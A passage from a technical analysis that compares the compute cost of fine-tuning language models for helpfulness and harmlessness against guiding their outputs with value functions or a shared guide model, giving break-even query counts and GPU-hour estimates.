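
Separate value functions cost less than fine-tuning only if q is below (F − V)/g, which is 288,000 queries here. The number of models doesn't affect this threshold, because both options repeat their training for each model. The shared guide costs less than separate value functions once m exceeds G/V, which is two models here, regardless of how many queries they answer.

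Sharing a guide across models has a limited effect on how its cost compares with that of fine-tuning. The shared guide costs less if q is below (F − G/m)/g. That limit is 216,000 queries for one model and 345,600 for ten, and it cannot exceed F/g, or 360,000, however many models share the guide. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day would reach 360,000 in 36 days. Beyond that point, guiding the responses alone costs more than fine-tuning each model separately.

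The overhead per response therefore matters more than portability for a busy service. PARGS's estimate implies an overhead of 0.47 GPU-seconds for Llama-2-7B, which raises F/g to about 766,000 queries. Best-of-10's overhead of 9 GPU-seconds lowers it to 40,000. F/g also rises, to 3.6 million, if fine-tuning a base model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute and the same small guide still works.

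The calculation assumes that all three options give equally good responses and that the developer tunes each model only once. If users need five balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, fine-tuning a separate version for each balance takes 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,000. A guide that takes the balance as an input, like PARM, still needs one training run. With 100,000 queries for each of the fifty versions, it would use about 1,430 GPU-hours.
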